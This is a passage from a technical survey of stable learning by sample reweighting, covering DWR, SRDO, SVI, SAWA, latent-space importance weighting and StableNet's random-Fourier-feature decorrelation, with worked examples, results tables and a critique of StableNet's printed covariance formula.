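Estimating the weights can take far more data than fitting the regression. Liu and colleagues obtain near-optimal rates across the full range of smoothness they consider only if the number of unlabelled inputs grows faster than the number of labelled examples, even when every moment of the weights is finite. For the least smooth density ratios they allow, it has to grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would then require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

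Liu and colleagues also assume that the model family contains the true relation between inputs and outcome. They leave misspecified models to future work, so their guarantee does not cover the case where stable learning has a bias to remove.

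## Ways to keep more of the sample

DWR and SRDO lose much of the effective sample by making the stable inputs (S) independent of one another, which is not necessary for removing the unstable inputs (V). Neither of the two conditions that Kuang and colleagues set for V concerns correlations within S. If V as a group is independent of S as a group, a weighted regression gives every unstable input a coefficient of zero, however strongly the inputs within each group are correlated.

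Leaving some inputs dependent on each other can preserve much more of the sample. Suppose S₁, S₂ and V are jointly normal with variance 1, S₁ and S₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and V has a correlation of 0.3 with each. Weights that make all three independent have an infinite mean square. Weights that make V independent of the pair, but leave the joint distribution of S₁ and S₂ unchanged, give an effective sample size of 87% of the actual one. The same percentage applies when making two inputs with a correlation of 0.31 independent, because 0.31 is the correlation between V and its best linear prediction from S₁ and S₂.

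To use this, an analyst has to find out which inputs belong together.

### Grouping inputs by how steady their correlations are

*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020), by some of the researchers behind SRDO, describes one way to keep more of the sample. Its algorithm uses inputs from several environments, without outcomes, to find which correlations stay the same. It groups inputs whose correlations with each other are steady, then learns weights that remove only the correlations between groups.

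Suppose three hospitals record patients' height, weight and income. The correlation between height and weight is 0.6 in all three, so those two inputs would go in one group. The correlation between height and income is 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, so income would go in another. The sample weights would then have to remove two correlations instead of three. With ten inputs in two groups of five, there are 25 pairs to decorrelate instead of 45.

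Correlations within a group remain, so a modelling error can still distort the coefficients of collinear stable inputs. This does little harm while those correlations hold, but it becomes harmful if a correlation that was steady in every observed environment breaks in a new one.

The method also needs data from more than one environment, whereas in the original problem the analyst has data from only one. Inputs without outcomes are often cheap to collect, but the analyst must know which environment each example came from, and the correlation between V and S must differ across environments. If it is the same in all of them, the method puts V in the stable group, and V keeps its coefficient.

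The relationship between two features can also change while their linear correlation stays the same. In the example with Y = S + S², the linear correlation between S and V is zero both in training and after the swap, but the relation between V and S² reverses. Grouping by linear correlation would put S and V together and leave V's coefficient at 0.278.

### A loop between weighting and selection

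Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), from the 2022 paper by Yu and colleagues, needs only one environment. It uses the training outcomes to estimate which inputs are stable, then stops trying to decorrelate those inputs from one another. The linear version works as follows:

1. Learn DWR weights that reduce the covariances of all pairs of inputs.
2. Fit a weighted model in which each input passes through a random gate, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. This is the stochastic gates method, applied to weighted data.
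3. Read off a number μ_j between 0 and 1 for each input j, and treat it as the probability that the input is stable. Average it over recent rounds to reduce fluctuations.
4. Learn new weights, multiplying the covariance of inputs j and k by the mask 1 − μ_j·μ_k before squaring it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Keep the inputs whose μ exceeds a threshold, and fit an ordinary unweighted regression to them.

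If two inputs each have a μ of 0.9, the mask is 0.19. The mask is squared, so their covariance counts for only 3.6% as much as in DWR, and the algorithm puts little weight on removing it. If one input has a μ of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the mask is 0.91 and the covariance counts for 83% as much.

The mask is close to 1 for two inputs that are both probably unstable, so SVI still decorrelates unstable inputs from one another. This is unnecessary and also reduces the effective sample size.

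SVI's weights depend on the outcomes, but only through the mask, which holds one number per input. This dependence is therefore looser than in the joint version of DWR, and SVI cannot directly lower the weight of examples it predicts badly.

A wrong guess might still reinforce itself. If V predicts the outcome well in the first round, its μ may be high, and the mask then preserves the correlation between V and the stable inputs. Yu and colleagues do not prove that the loop converges, but in their simulation the later rounds worked as intended. They restored many of the correlations among the stable inputs that the first weights had weakened, while the correlation between S and V kept falling.

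### How weak the remaining correlation has to be

Selection can also make up for imperfect weights. Theorem 3.1 of the SVI paper adapts a 2006 result by Peng Zhao and Bin Yu on when the lasso finds the right inputs. The outcome is a linear function of S plus noise and an omitted term g(S), which is uncorrelated with S. The condition is

|Cov(V, S) · Cov(S)⁻¹ · sign(β_S)| ≤ 1 − η

for every unstable input, where η is a positive margin and sign(β_S) lists the signs of the true stable coefficients. To check it, regress an unstable input on the stable ones, reverse the sign of each coefficient whose stable input lowers the outcome, and add the coefficients up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. The theorem then says that the lasso selects exactly the stable inputs with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, if the penalty grows at a suitable rate.

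Suppose S₁ and S₂ are uncorrelated and both raise the outcome, and V has a correlation of 0.6 with each. These correlations total 1.2, so the condition fails. The lasso selects V because a coefficient of 1 on V can replace coefficients of 0.6 on both S₁ and S₂, which lowers the penalty. The weights do not have to bring the correlations to zero to prevent this. Reducing each to 0.4 lowers the total to 0.8, and using the stable inputs then gives the lower penalty.

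However, the theorem's proof also requires V to be uncorrelated with g(S), which the stated conditions do not guarantee. The example with Y = S + S² satisfies those conditions after centring, since S and V are uncorrelated and the total is zero. But the theorem's penalty becomes negligible relative to the squared error as n grows, so the lasso approaches ordinary least squares and V keeps its coefficient of 0.278. Selection relaxes the requirement on the correlation between V and S, but the weights must still remove the correlation between V and the omitted term.

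A penalty that does not fade can remove a leftover coefficient. In the same example, minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.27 times the sum of absolute coefficients sets V's coefficient to zero. It also shrinks S's coefficient from 1 to 0.6, but refitting on S alone restores it. This is a good reason for SVI to use the sparse model only to choose inputs and discard its coefficients.

### What the loop adds

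Yu and colleagues tested SVI on the simulation in which every pair of stable inputs has a correlation of 0.9 before selection. The table shows the results for 1,000 training examples and a bias rate of 2.5.

| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation across environments | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 |
| Stochastic gates, no weights | 0.498 | 0.133 | 0.694 |
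| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.023 | 0.413 |
| SVI, full loop | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 |

Most of the improvement comes before the loop begins. One round of SVI starts from ordinary DWR weights, yet its mean error is far below DWR's. The weights are good enough for identifying which inputs matter. They are too uneven for a precise final regression, but SVI's last step does not use them. Selection without weights does worse than least squares, so both weighting and selection are necessary here.

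The full loop reduced the mean error by a further 0.018. It helped more in some other settings. With 1,500 examples and a bias rate of 3, for example, the mean error was 0.443 for least squares, 0.364 after one round and 0.330 after the full loop. SVI also had a much larger effective sample size than DWR.

The nonlinear version replaces DWR with SRDO and runs only once, because Yu and colleagues found it hard to feed the probabilities μ back into SRDO's shuffling. Definite groups would make this simpler, since an analyst could shuffle all the columns of a group together to keep the relationships within it. The nonlinear version cannot preserve the correlations among stable inputs, but it still did well. With 25,000 examples, a bias rate of 2.2 and an outcome from a random network, its mean error was 0.126, compared with 0.208 for stochastic gates, 0.469 for SRDO and 0.498 for an unweighted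 network.

In a test on King County house prices that used the same training period as the SRDO test, SVI had a lower error than the methods without its selection step in four of the five later periods. Its advantage was largest for the newest houses, where the predictions again rely on extrapolation.

The researchers also predicted whether adults earned more than $50,000 a year, training on white women and testing on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods performed about equally well on the other groups of women. All the methods did worse on men, but SVI's performance fell least. The training data contain no men, so they cannot show whether the same job and education predict the same income for men as for women. If not, part of the drop in performance comes from a difference that reweighting cannot correct.

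### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA), from the 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues, runs an existing weighting method ten times from different random starting points and gives each example the average of its ten weights. It works with DWR, SRDO or SVI.

In the stricter version of DWR, the average of valid sets of weights is also valid because the equations are linear. For SRDO, Yu and colleagues prove a similar result when least-squares importance fitting estimates the density ratio with a model that is linear in its parameters. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like such models.

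Ordinary DWR lets the weighted means vary, so averaging sets of weights can bring some correlation back. Averaging the two equally good sets of uneven weights for the pictures of dogs and water gives a weight of 0.75 to pictures with both or neither and 2 to the rest. This leaves a covariance of 0.05, a third of the original 0.15, because one set makes dogs common and the other makes them rare, and mixing them makes dogs and water occur together again. The problem is small if all the sets have similar weighted means.

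Averaging makes the weights more even because their accidental differences partly cancel. For two weights a and b,

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

so the squared average is below the average square whenever a and b differ. Suppose each of K sets averages 1 and has a mean square of 1 + v, and the weights in any two sets have a correlation of c across examples. The mean square of the averaged weights is

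1 + v · [c + (1 − c)/K]

If a single set of weights has a mean square of 4, its effective sample size is 25% of n. Averaging ten uncorrelated sets raises this to 77%. If the correlation c between sets is 0.5, averaging ten raises it only to 38%, and adding more sets cannot raise it above 40%. Yu and colleagues found that using more than ten sets improved prediction little.

Averaging keeps the variation that all the sets share. Some of this variation is needed to remove the dependence between inputs, and some is systematic error in the weighting method. The paper's decomposition of the weight error likewise has a bias term that averaging does not affect, a variance term that shrinks as 1/K, and a term for the similarity between sets.

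Much of the accidental variation in DWR probably comes from the random starting weights. With 2,000 weights and a few dozen conditions, gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the loss, so the random starting values remain in all other directions. For the stricter version, if the requirement that weights be non-negative is ignored, averaging the results over infinitely many random starts centred on zero would give the same weights as a single run with a penalty on squared weights.

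### Results with and without averaging

The table gives mean errors in Yu and colleagues' linear simulations, first with one set of weights and then with ten averaged sets.

| Correlation within S and within V | Examples | Bias rate | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.393 | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.359 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.861 → 0.853 | 0.488 → 0.465 | 0.706 → 0.653 |
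| 0.7 and 0.7 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.682 → 0.563 | 0.496 → 0.488 | 0.458 → 0.439 |

Averaging reduced the mean error in all but one of the paper's comparisons, including those with neural networks, and in the exception the error rose by only 0.001. The gains were often too small to change which method was best. In the first row, DWR still has a much higher error than least squares after averaging, and SRDO only matches least squares.

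The second row shows SVI's main failure. With strong correlation in both groups and 1,000 examples, its mean error was 0.706, against 0.602 for least squares, and its largest error was 0.991, against 0.860. Averaging did not eliminate this difference. The mask may explain it, because it preserves correlations among stable inputs but not among unstable ones. With twice as much data, SVI was the best of the four methods, but an analyst would have trouble knowing whether a real data set is large enough for SVI to work well.

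The largest gains came with nonlinear outcomes. With 25,000 examples and a bias rate of 2.2, averaging cut SRDO's mean error from 0.469 to 0.201. Much of SRDO's error in that test must therefore have come from chance differences between trained networks rather than from weights that independence requires. The nonlinear version of SVI still had a lower error, at 0.126 without averaging and 0.121 with it.

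Yu and colleagues also found that averaging the weights from separate runs gave a lower prediction error than averaging the regression coefficients. A moving average of the weights within a single run barely changed them, because successive sets of weights were too similar.

On real data, averaging reduced the error on house prices in most cases, and it clearly helped on the income task when models trained on white women predicted men's incomes. It also improved every reweighting method on five yes-or-no tasks from US census surveys (employment, income, moving house, public health coverage and travel time to work). The models for these tasks were trained on Alabama or South Carolina and tested on the other 49 states. All these gains are relative to the same method with a single set of weights, so they are evidence for averaging, not for reweighting itself.

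### Choosing among the repairs

| Method | Information beyond the training inputs | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation between groups | Inputs from several known environments | A grouping step, then weights for fewer pairs | Correlations that were steady so far may change |
| SVI | Training outcomes | Several rounds, each of order n·p², one after another | Strong correlation among unstable inputs |
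| SAWA | None | Ten runs, which can take place at the same time | Cannot correct errors shared by all runs |

SAWA is the easiest to adopt, but its speed advantage depends on having enough processors, because ten runs of DWR involve more total work than five rounds of SVI. When the stable inputs are strongly correlated and the unstable ones are not, SVI reduces the error more than SAWA does, and combining the two reduces it further. Neither paper by Yu and colleagues tests decorrelation between groups, so there is no direct comparison of that method's errors with those of SAWA and SVI.

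### Flattening weights when the test inputs are known

Recent work on ordinary importance weighting offers other ways to limit uneven weights, but it assumes the analyst has a sample of inputs from the test environment. One way is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, a power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 1/2 turns weights of 4 and 1/4 into 2 and 1/2.

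In the example with Y = S + S², taking the square root of SRDO's weights raises the effective sample size from 67% to 91% of n. V's coefficient is then 0.15, about halfway between zero and the 0.278 that least squares gives.

The best power depends on the noise, the sample size and the modelling error. In their 2026 paper on model averaging, Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a regression for each of several powers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and average the coefficients. They decide how much each regression counts by comparing the average's predictions on the test inputs with those of the fully weighted regression, which has little bias but may be noisy, and adding a penalty for variance. They prove that if the model is misspecified, the result approaches the best possible average of these regressions. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, almost all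 of the average comes from regressions with powers near zero. The proofs assume that the density ratio has an upper limit.

The researchers tested the method by predicting birth weights in the United States in 2024 from small samples of births in 2016. Full importance weighting did worse than ordinary least squares at every sample size from 50 to 200, and the averaged regression did best, but the differences were tiny. With 200 births, the mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in each trial by 0.0005 kg² for the averaged regression, 0.0009 for least squares and 0.0010 for full weighting.

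This approach does not carry over directly to stable learning, because the analyst has no test inputs with which to compare the powers. Comparing them on held-out training data instead would favour equal weights whenever V helps prediction there.

### Weighting in fewer dimensions

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) compute the weights in fewer dimensions. They train a neural network on labelled data to compress the inputs into a short representation U, estimate the density ratio of U between the training and test data, and fit a weighted classifier on U.

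If U contains everything in the inputs that helps to predict the outcome, the new weight is the average of the original weights among examples with the same U. For any fixed classifier based on U, this reduces the variance of the weighted loss by

E[loss² · Var(original weight | U)]

without changing its average. Changes in irrelevant inputs no longer make the weights uneven. In one of the paper's models, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and the test density of input j rises or falls in a straight line with slope 2τ_j. In large samples, each irrelevant input multiplies the excess error of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ_j²/3. With twenty irrelevant inputs and τ_j = 0.5, ordinary weighting has about five times the excess error of weighting on U.

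The method had the highest accuracy of four variants on all six data sets in the paper. On a simulated set of two interlocking crescents, it reached 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for the same representation without weights and 81.6% with weights from the original inputs. The experiments also flattened the weights, a step the theorems do not cover. The results were weaker with a network pretrained on a large image collection. When the test pictures came from Amazon's website, accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation.

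For stable learning, the difficult step is the first one, learning the representation. A representation that kept the stable variables and discarded V would already solve the problem, and the remaining weights would only match a known test population. But Jiao and colleagues train the representation on unweighted data, where V can look useful. A network of limited capacity may then keep V in place of stable information it failed to capture, and weights based on U cannot recover that information.

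## Decorrelating the features of a deep network

The methods so far start from a table whose columns already have meanings, such as floor area or income, but photographs have no such columns. StableNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to compute features from each picture and learns sample weights that make those features independent. It needs labelled pictures but no environment labels, and it produces an ordinary image classifier.

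### Why not decorrelate the pixels

The same pixel may show part of a dog in one photograph and water in the next, so it is neither a stable nor an unstable variable. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in every environment, and an object's outline consists of relationships among pixels. Weights that removed all these relationships would favour pictures that look like random noise.

There are also too many pixels to decorrelate directly. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested takes images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so it has 2,352 inputs, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Its last hidden layer has only 16 features, which form 120 pairs.

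StableNet treats the network as two functions. The function f turns a picture x into a list of features z = f(x), and g turns those features into a probability for each category. In ResNet-18, g is a single layer that works much like a logistic regression on 512 features. Like the linear models, it can wrongly use water features to make up for a nonlinear effect of the dog features that it cannot represent.

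Applying DWR's loss to z would remove only linear correlation, which was not enough in the example with Y = S + S². Zhang and colleagues report that nonlinear dependence is common among visual features.

### A kernel test for any kind of dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures every kind of dependence between two features. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

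k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)²/2)

which is 1 for equal values and falls towards zero as they move apart. For features A and B and n examples, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of examples, once using their values of A and once using their values of B. This gives two n × n tables.
2. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the results.

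The result is large when examples with similar values of A also tend to have similar values of B. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if A and B are independent. The distance covariance that Huling and colleagues used for doses works much the same way.

HSIC requires a lot of computation because it compares every example with every other. *RFFNet* (2022) describes this as a general limit of kernel methods, whose computation and storage grow at least with the square of the sample size. Zhang and colleagues rejected HSIC because this growth made it unsuitable for training deep networks on large data sets. HSIC can still be practical in some applications, and Fei, Luo and colleagues use a sample-weighted HSIC loss in a recommendation system in *Stable and Adaptive Fusion for Multi-domain Multi-task Recommendation*.

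### Replacing the kernel with random cosines

StableNet uses random Fourier features instead. Each one is a cosine function

h(a) = √2 · cos(ωa + φ)

with ω drawn from a standard normal distribution and φ drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Gundersen (2019), in *Random Fourier Features*, explains the technique, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernels. It works because

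h(a) · h(a′) = cos(ω(a − a′)) + cos(ω(a + a′) + 2φ)

Averaging over φ removes the last term, and averaging the other term over ω gives exp(−(a − a′)²/2), the Gaussian kernel. A few random cosines can therefore replace the table of comparisons between examples.

To compare features A and B, StableNet draws five such functions for each, u₁ to u₅ and v₁ to v₅. It calculates the covariance of every u with every v, which gives a 5 × 5 cross-covariance matrix. The dependence score is the sum of the squared entries, known as the squared Frobenius norm:

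I(A, B) = Σ_a Σ_b Cov(u_a(A), v_b(B))²

The computation needed for this score grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the 25 covariances take about 25,000 multiplications, while multiplying the two HSIC tables takes a million.

If the covariance were zero for every possible pair of cosine functions, A and B would be independent. Five functions per feature cannot guarantee independence, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on independence tests to argue that five are enough in practice. Those tests are applied to fixed data, whereas StableNet changes the weights to make the score small. It could find weights that cancel those 25 covariances and leave others large. Drawing new functions at every step would make this less likely.

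### Detecting the link between V and S²

In the three-valued example, S and V have a linear covariance of zero, and the covariance of V with S² is 0.267. Take ω = 1 and φ = 0 for the function of S, and ω = 1 and φ = 3π/2 for the function of V. The function of S is 1.414 when S is 0 and 0.764 when S is −1 or 1. The function of V is 1.190 when V is 1 and −1.190 when V is −1. They can be written as

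u(S) = 1.414 − 0.650·S² and v(V) = 1.190·V

so their covariance is −0.650 × 1.190 × 0.267 = −0.206. The cosine of S picks up the dependence because it is curved, and nobody had to know that S² was the relevant power.

Another draw might miss the dependence, because if φ = 0 for V, the cosine has the same value at V = 1 and V = −1 and the covariance is zero. Averaged over all possible draws, the squared covariance is 0.0109, which equals the HSIC of S and V with Gaussian kernels. With five functions for each variable, the score therefore averages 25 × 0.0109 = 0.27. SRDO's weights for this example make S and V fully independent, so they would reduce the score to zero whichever functions were drawn.

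The result also depends on the scale of the features. Over a narrow range of values, a cosine is almost a straight line, so it detects little beyond linear correlation. Dividing S by ten leaves its relationship with V intact but reduces the average squared covariance by a factor of nearly 5,000. A network could produce features on this scale and compensate with larger coefficients in the final layer. Standardising the features before applying the cosines would avoid the problem.

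### Training the network and the weights in turn

For a network with m features, StableNet adds up the scores of all the pairs and looks for the weights that minimise the total:

w = argmin Σ_{i<j} ‖C_ij(w)‖²

Here C_ij(w) is the weighted cross-covariance matrix of features i and j. The weights must be non-negative and average 1. With the weights fixed, the network minimises the weighted prediction loss

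Σ w_i · ℓ(g(f(x_i)), y_i)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. All the weights start at 1, and training then alternates between the two problems. The loss for the weights does not contain the picture labels, so StableNet cannot directly lower the weight of pictures that it classifies badly, as the joint version of DWR can.

DWR learns one weight for every training example and keeps them all in memory. Doing the same for a large image collection would be costly, because every change to the network changes the features of every picture. Networks also train on small batches of pictures, and one batch may give a poor picture of the correlations in the full data. StableNet therefore keeps k saved sets of features and weights, each the size of one batch, and does the following for each new batch:

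1. Pass the pictures through f to obtain their features.
2. Join these features to the k saved sets.
3. Adjust the weights of the current batch to reduce the dependence loss over the combined data, keeping the saved weights fixed. This step can run several times.
4. Update f and g using the weighted prediction loss on the current batch.
5. Merge the batch into each saved set by a moving average.

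The last step uses the formulas

Z_saved ← α · Z_saved + (1 − α) · Z_batch

w_saved ← α · w_saved + (1 − α) · w_batch

with a different α for each set. A large α preserves information from many past batches, while a small one follows the latest batches closely. The memory needed for features and weights depends on k and the batch size, not on the size of the training set.

Zhang and colleagues also add a weight-decay penalty with a strength of 0.3 when they learn the sample weights. Like DWR's penalty on squared weights, it favours even weights.

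After training, StableNet discards the sample weights. A new picture passes only through f and g, so prediction takes no longer than with the same network trained normally.

### Changing the cosines and the saved sets

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method on NICO, a collection of photographs with ten contexts for each category, such as "on grass" or "running". A version of StableNet that removed only linear correlation did worse than the full method, and they concluded that nonlinear dependence stops networks from learning the true link between pictures and labels.

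They also varied the number of Fourier features, using up to ten for each original feature. More Fourier features make the final features more independent but take more computation. To reduce the computation, they calculated dependence for a random sample of the features, such as 30% of them. With 512 features, a 30% sample contains only about 9% of the pairs.

With no saved sets, the weights came from each batch alone and accuracy varied noticeably. As the saved sets grew, accuracy rose slightly and varied much less. The saved sets therefore mainly made results more consistent, which fits their purpose of making each batch's weights depend less on which pictures are in it.

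According to the README of the released code, *StableNet*, several settings affect performance and need careful tuning. Results also vary with the task, software, hardware and random seed. This variation makes it even harder to choose settings using data from a single environment.

### More conditions than weights

ResNet-18's 512 features form 130,816 pairs. With 25 covariances for each pair, StableNet has to bring about 3.3 million values towards zero. If a batch has 128 images, StableNet can adjust only 128 weights at a time.

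Exact decorrelation is impossible on this scale even without the cosines. At most n − 1 varying features can be uncorrelated across n examples, however the examples are weighted. One saved set and one batch, each of 128 examples, provide 256 examples, so at most 255 features can be uncorrelated. StableNet can reduce the total dependence, but much of it has to remain.

StableNet also lacks the variable selection that Yu and colleagues added to make up for imperfect weights, so a leftover association between dog and water features can still affect the final layer.

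Each batch's weights also have a fixed total. Suppose 1% of the pictures show a dog on dry land. About 28% of batches of 128 pictures will contain no such picture, but the weights in each of those batches still add up to 128. The saved sets may show that dogs and water are correlated, but StableNet can't give more weight to dry-land dogs in a batch that has none.

### Independence between pairs only

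*Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) notes that Xu and colleagues' theorem requires mutually independent features, but StableNet compares only two features at a time. In the example with two coin flips, every covariance between a cosine of V and a cosine of either coin is zero, so StableNet would leave the weights equal and V would keep its coefficient of −0.4.

A cosine of the two coins' sum would detect the problem. The function cos(π(S₁ + S₂)) is −1 when exactly one coin shows 1 and +1 otherwise, and its covariance with V is −0.4. But such a test would have to cover every group of three features, and 512 features form about 22 million groups. Comparing each feature with random cosines of all the others at once avoids listing the groups. With hundreds of features, though, these cosines would probably reveal little in a small batch.

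Later methods have kept the pairwise loss. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) combines random Fourier features with sample weights and minimises the total dependence over pairs of features. *OOD-GNN* (2021) applies Fourier-feature decorrelation to graph neural networks, again alternating between updating the sample weights and updating the network.

### Features that mix the dog with the water

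The theorem also assumes fixed inputs, whereas StableNet's features change throughout training. Sample weights that suit the current features may not suit the features after the network's next update. The network's own loss has no term for dependence between features, so only the sample weights are optimized to reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with disentanglement, which changes the features themselves so that each one represents a separate property. They tried models based on variational autoencoders, which are commonly used for this, but none beat an ordinary ResNet-18. StableNet avoids constraining the features, but it therefore can't ensure that the dog and the water are represented by different features.

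To see why this matters, let D be 1 if a picture shows a dog and −1 if not, and let W be the same for water. As before, 40% of the pictures have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The correlation between D and W is 0.6. Suppose the network learns these two features:

z₁ = (D + W)/2 and z₂ = (D − W)/2

The final layer can still recover the dog exactly, since D = z₁ + z₂, so representing D and W as separate features does not lower the prediction loss. When dog and water are both present or both absent, z₂ is 0 and z₁ is 1 or −1. When only one is present, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is 1 or −1.

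In every picture, exactly one of the two features is zero, so they are strongly dependent. Weights can make them independent only by removing one kind of picture altogether. Starting from equal weights, StableNet would lower its dependence score by giving less weight to the rare pictures that show a dog without water or water without a dog. In the limit, every dog would be in water and the correlation between D and W would rise from 0.6 to 1. The penalty on uneven weights would limit this change but not reverse it.

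This example is extreme, because real features take many values and rarely split so neatly. But it shows that features can be independent even when the objects and backgrounds they describe are not.

Even when each feature describes only one thing, the network may recognize dogs imperfectly. Water can then help correct the network's mistakes, as color did for the imperfect shape detector in Colored MNIST, and making the features independent will not remove water's coefficient.

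### Averaging unrelated pictures

Another difficulty is that the moving average for the saved sets works row by row. It averages the features of the first picture in one batch with those of the first picture in the next, although the two pictures are unrelated. After many batches, a saved row does not describe any actual picture.

If the network stays the same, this averaging reduces the features' variance but leaves their linear correlations unchanged. It removes most nonlinear dependence, however, because averages of many unrelated examples are close to jointly normal, and jointly normal features with no correlation are independent. With α = 0.9, the covariance of V with S² in the three-valued example falls from 0.267 to 0.001.

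A saved set with a large α therefore contains little of the nonlinear dependence that the cosines are meant to detect. The current batch and saved sets with a small α still contain it, but they cover far fewer pictures. Keeping the rows of a few earlier batches unchanged would need no more memory than the same number of averaged sets, although their features would become outdated as the network trained.

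### Squared weights in the printed covariance

For two cosine functions u and v, the covariance in the weighted distribution is

average of w·u·v − (average of w·u) · (average of w·v)

DWR uses a covariance of this form. The formula printed in the StableNet paper instead multiplies both u and v by the weight before centring them. Apart from a factor close to 1, this gives

average of w²·u·v − (average of w·u) · (average of w·v)

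In the dog and water pictures, the weights that make D and W independent are 0.625 for the common kinds of picture and 2.5 for the rare ones. With these weights, and with D and W themselves in place of the cosines, the correct formula gives a covariance of zero. The printed formula gives −0.94 because it squares the weights, which exaggerates the influence of the rare pictures.

The printed covariance is zero at weights of 0.833 and 1.667, which make the rare pictures count twice as much as the common ones instead of four times as much. These weights are the square roots of the correct ones, rescaled to average 1, so the mistake has the same effect here as deliberately flattening the weights with a power of 1/2. The effective sample size is 90% of n instead of 64%, but a correlation of 0.33 remains between D and W, over half of the original.

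Squaring the weights has a further effect when u and v have non-zero averages. If both were always 1, their true covariance would be zero under any weights, but the printed formula would give the variance of the weights. Random cosines usually have a non-zero average, so minimising the printed loss also discourages uneven weights, even when independence requires them.

The formula may be a misprint that never affected the experiments. The README does not give a formula for the weighted covariance, so finding out requires checking the function that computes it in the source code. A simple test is to run that function on the dog and water data with weights of 0.625 and 2.5. A correct implementation will return zero for every pair of cosines, apart from rounding, while one that follows the printed formula generally will not.

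## How well deep decorrelation works on images

Whichever covariance formula the code uses, the practical question is whether StableNet predicts better than the same network trained without weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2021 on four collections of pictures:

- PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS has photographs of five kinds of object from four older collections.
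- NICO has photographs of 19 categories, each in ten contexts that differ from one category to the next.
- MNIST-M has handwritten digits on patches cut from 200 photographs.

Each style, older collection, context or background photograph counts as one environment.

The tests had four settings. In the classic setting, the networks trained on three environments with similar numbers of pictures and then classified pictures from a fourth. In the unbalanced setting, one of the three training environments supplied most of the pictures, for example in a 5:1:1 ratio. The flexible setting also let the environments differ between categories, so that birds might appear in trees and fish in water. The adversarial setting, used only with MNIST-M, took the background most common behind one digit in training and put it behind a different digit in the test.

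### The 2021 results

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The plain network is a ResNet-18, except on MNIST-M, where it is a small network with four convolutional layers.

| Test | Plain network | Best rival | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, 5:1:1 | 72.93 | 76.06 (RSC) | 79.66 |
| PACS, 3:1:1 | 78.07 | 81.20 (RSC) | 82.44 |
| PACS, 2:1:1 | 75.52 | 78.34 (RSC) | 80.42 |
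| PACS, classic | 79.90 | 85.15 (RSC) | 84.69 |
| VLCS, 5:1:1 | 61.54 | 64.54 (JiGen) | 67.99 |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) | 77.65 |
| NICO, flexible, 5:1:1 | 51.71 | 57.59 (RSC) | 59.76 |
| MNIST-M, adversarial | 83.82 | 86.11 (DG-MMLD) | 87.94 |

During training, RSC hides the features the network relies on most, JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the pictures, and DG-MMLD sorts the pictures into environments by itself.

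StableNet beat the plain network in every row, but its gain did not change steadily with the imbalance in the data. On PACS, the gain was 6.7 points at 5:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1, 4.9 at 2:1:1 and 4.8 in the classic setting. The plain network also did worse at 2:1:1 than at 3:1:1, despite the more balanced data, so the splits probably differed in other ways too. In the flexible tests on VLCS, the plain network's accuracy was 75.93% at 3:1:1 and only 36.49% at 2:1:1. The random choice of environments for each category can evidently affect accuracy far more than the training method does.

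MNIST-M gives a clearer pattern because the researchers varied how often the dominant background appeared. StableNet gained 0.4 points over the plain network when backgrounds were random, 7.3 when one background made up 90% of a digit's training images, and 9.4 at 95%. A method that breaks the link between background and label should help more as that link gets stronger. The test also suits StableNet unusually well, since the small network has far fewer features to decorrelate than ResNet-18.

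The theory fits PACS less well, because a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognise sketches. These may look unlike anything in the training data, and reweighting cannot add the missing images. StableNet still gained 4.4 points on sketches in the classic setting, but the independence theorems do not explain this gain.

### What the saliency maps can show

A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most alter the network's score for a category. In the examples Zhang and colleagues published, the plain network's maps were bright on both the object and its surroundings, while StableNet's were bright mainly on the object. JiGen's maps had bright lines, which the researchers attribute to the edges of its puzzle pieces. This suggests that the maps reflect what a network learned in training.

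They are weaker evidence about what happens in a new environment. A network may barely respond to small changes in the water and still change its prediction when grass replaces the water. A few example pictures also cannot show how often the network relies on the background, or how much this reduces its accuracy. Swapping the backgrounds and counting the errors, as Bersch and colleagues did with other models, would measure this directly.

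### Comparisons after 2021

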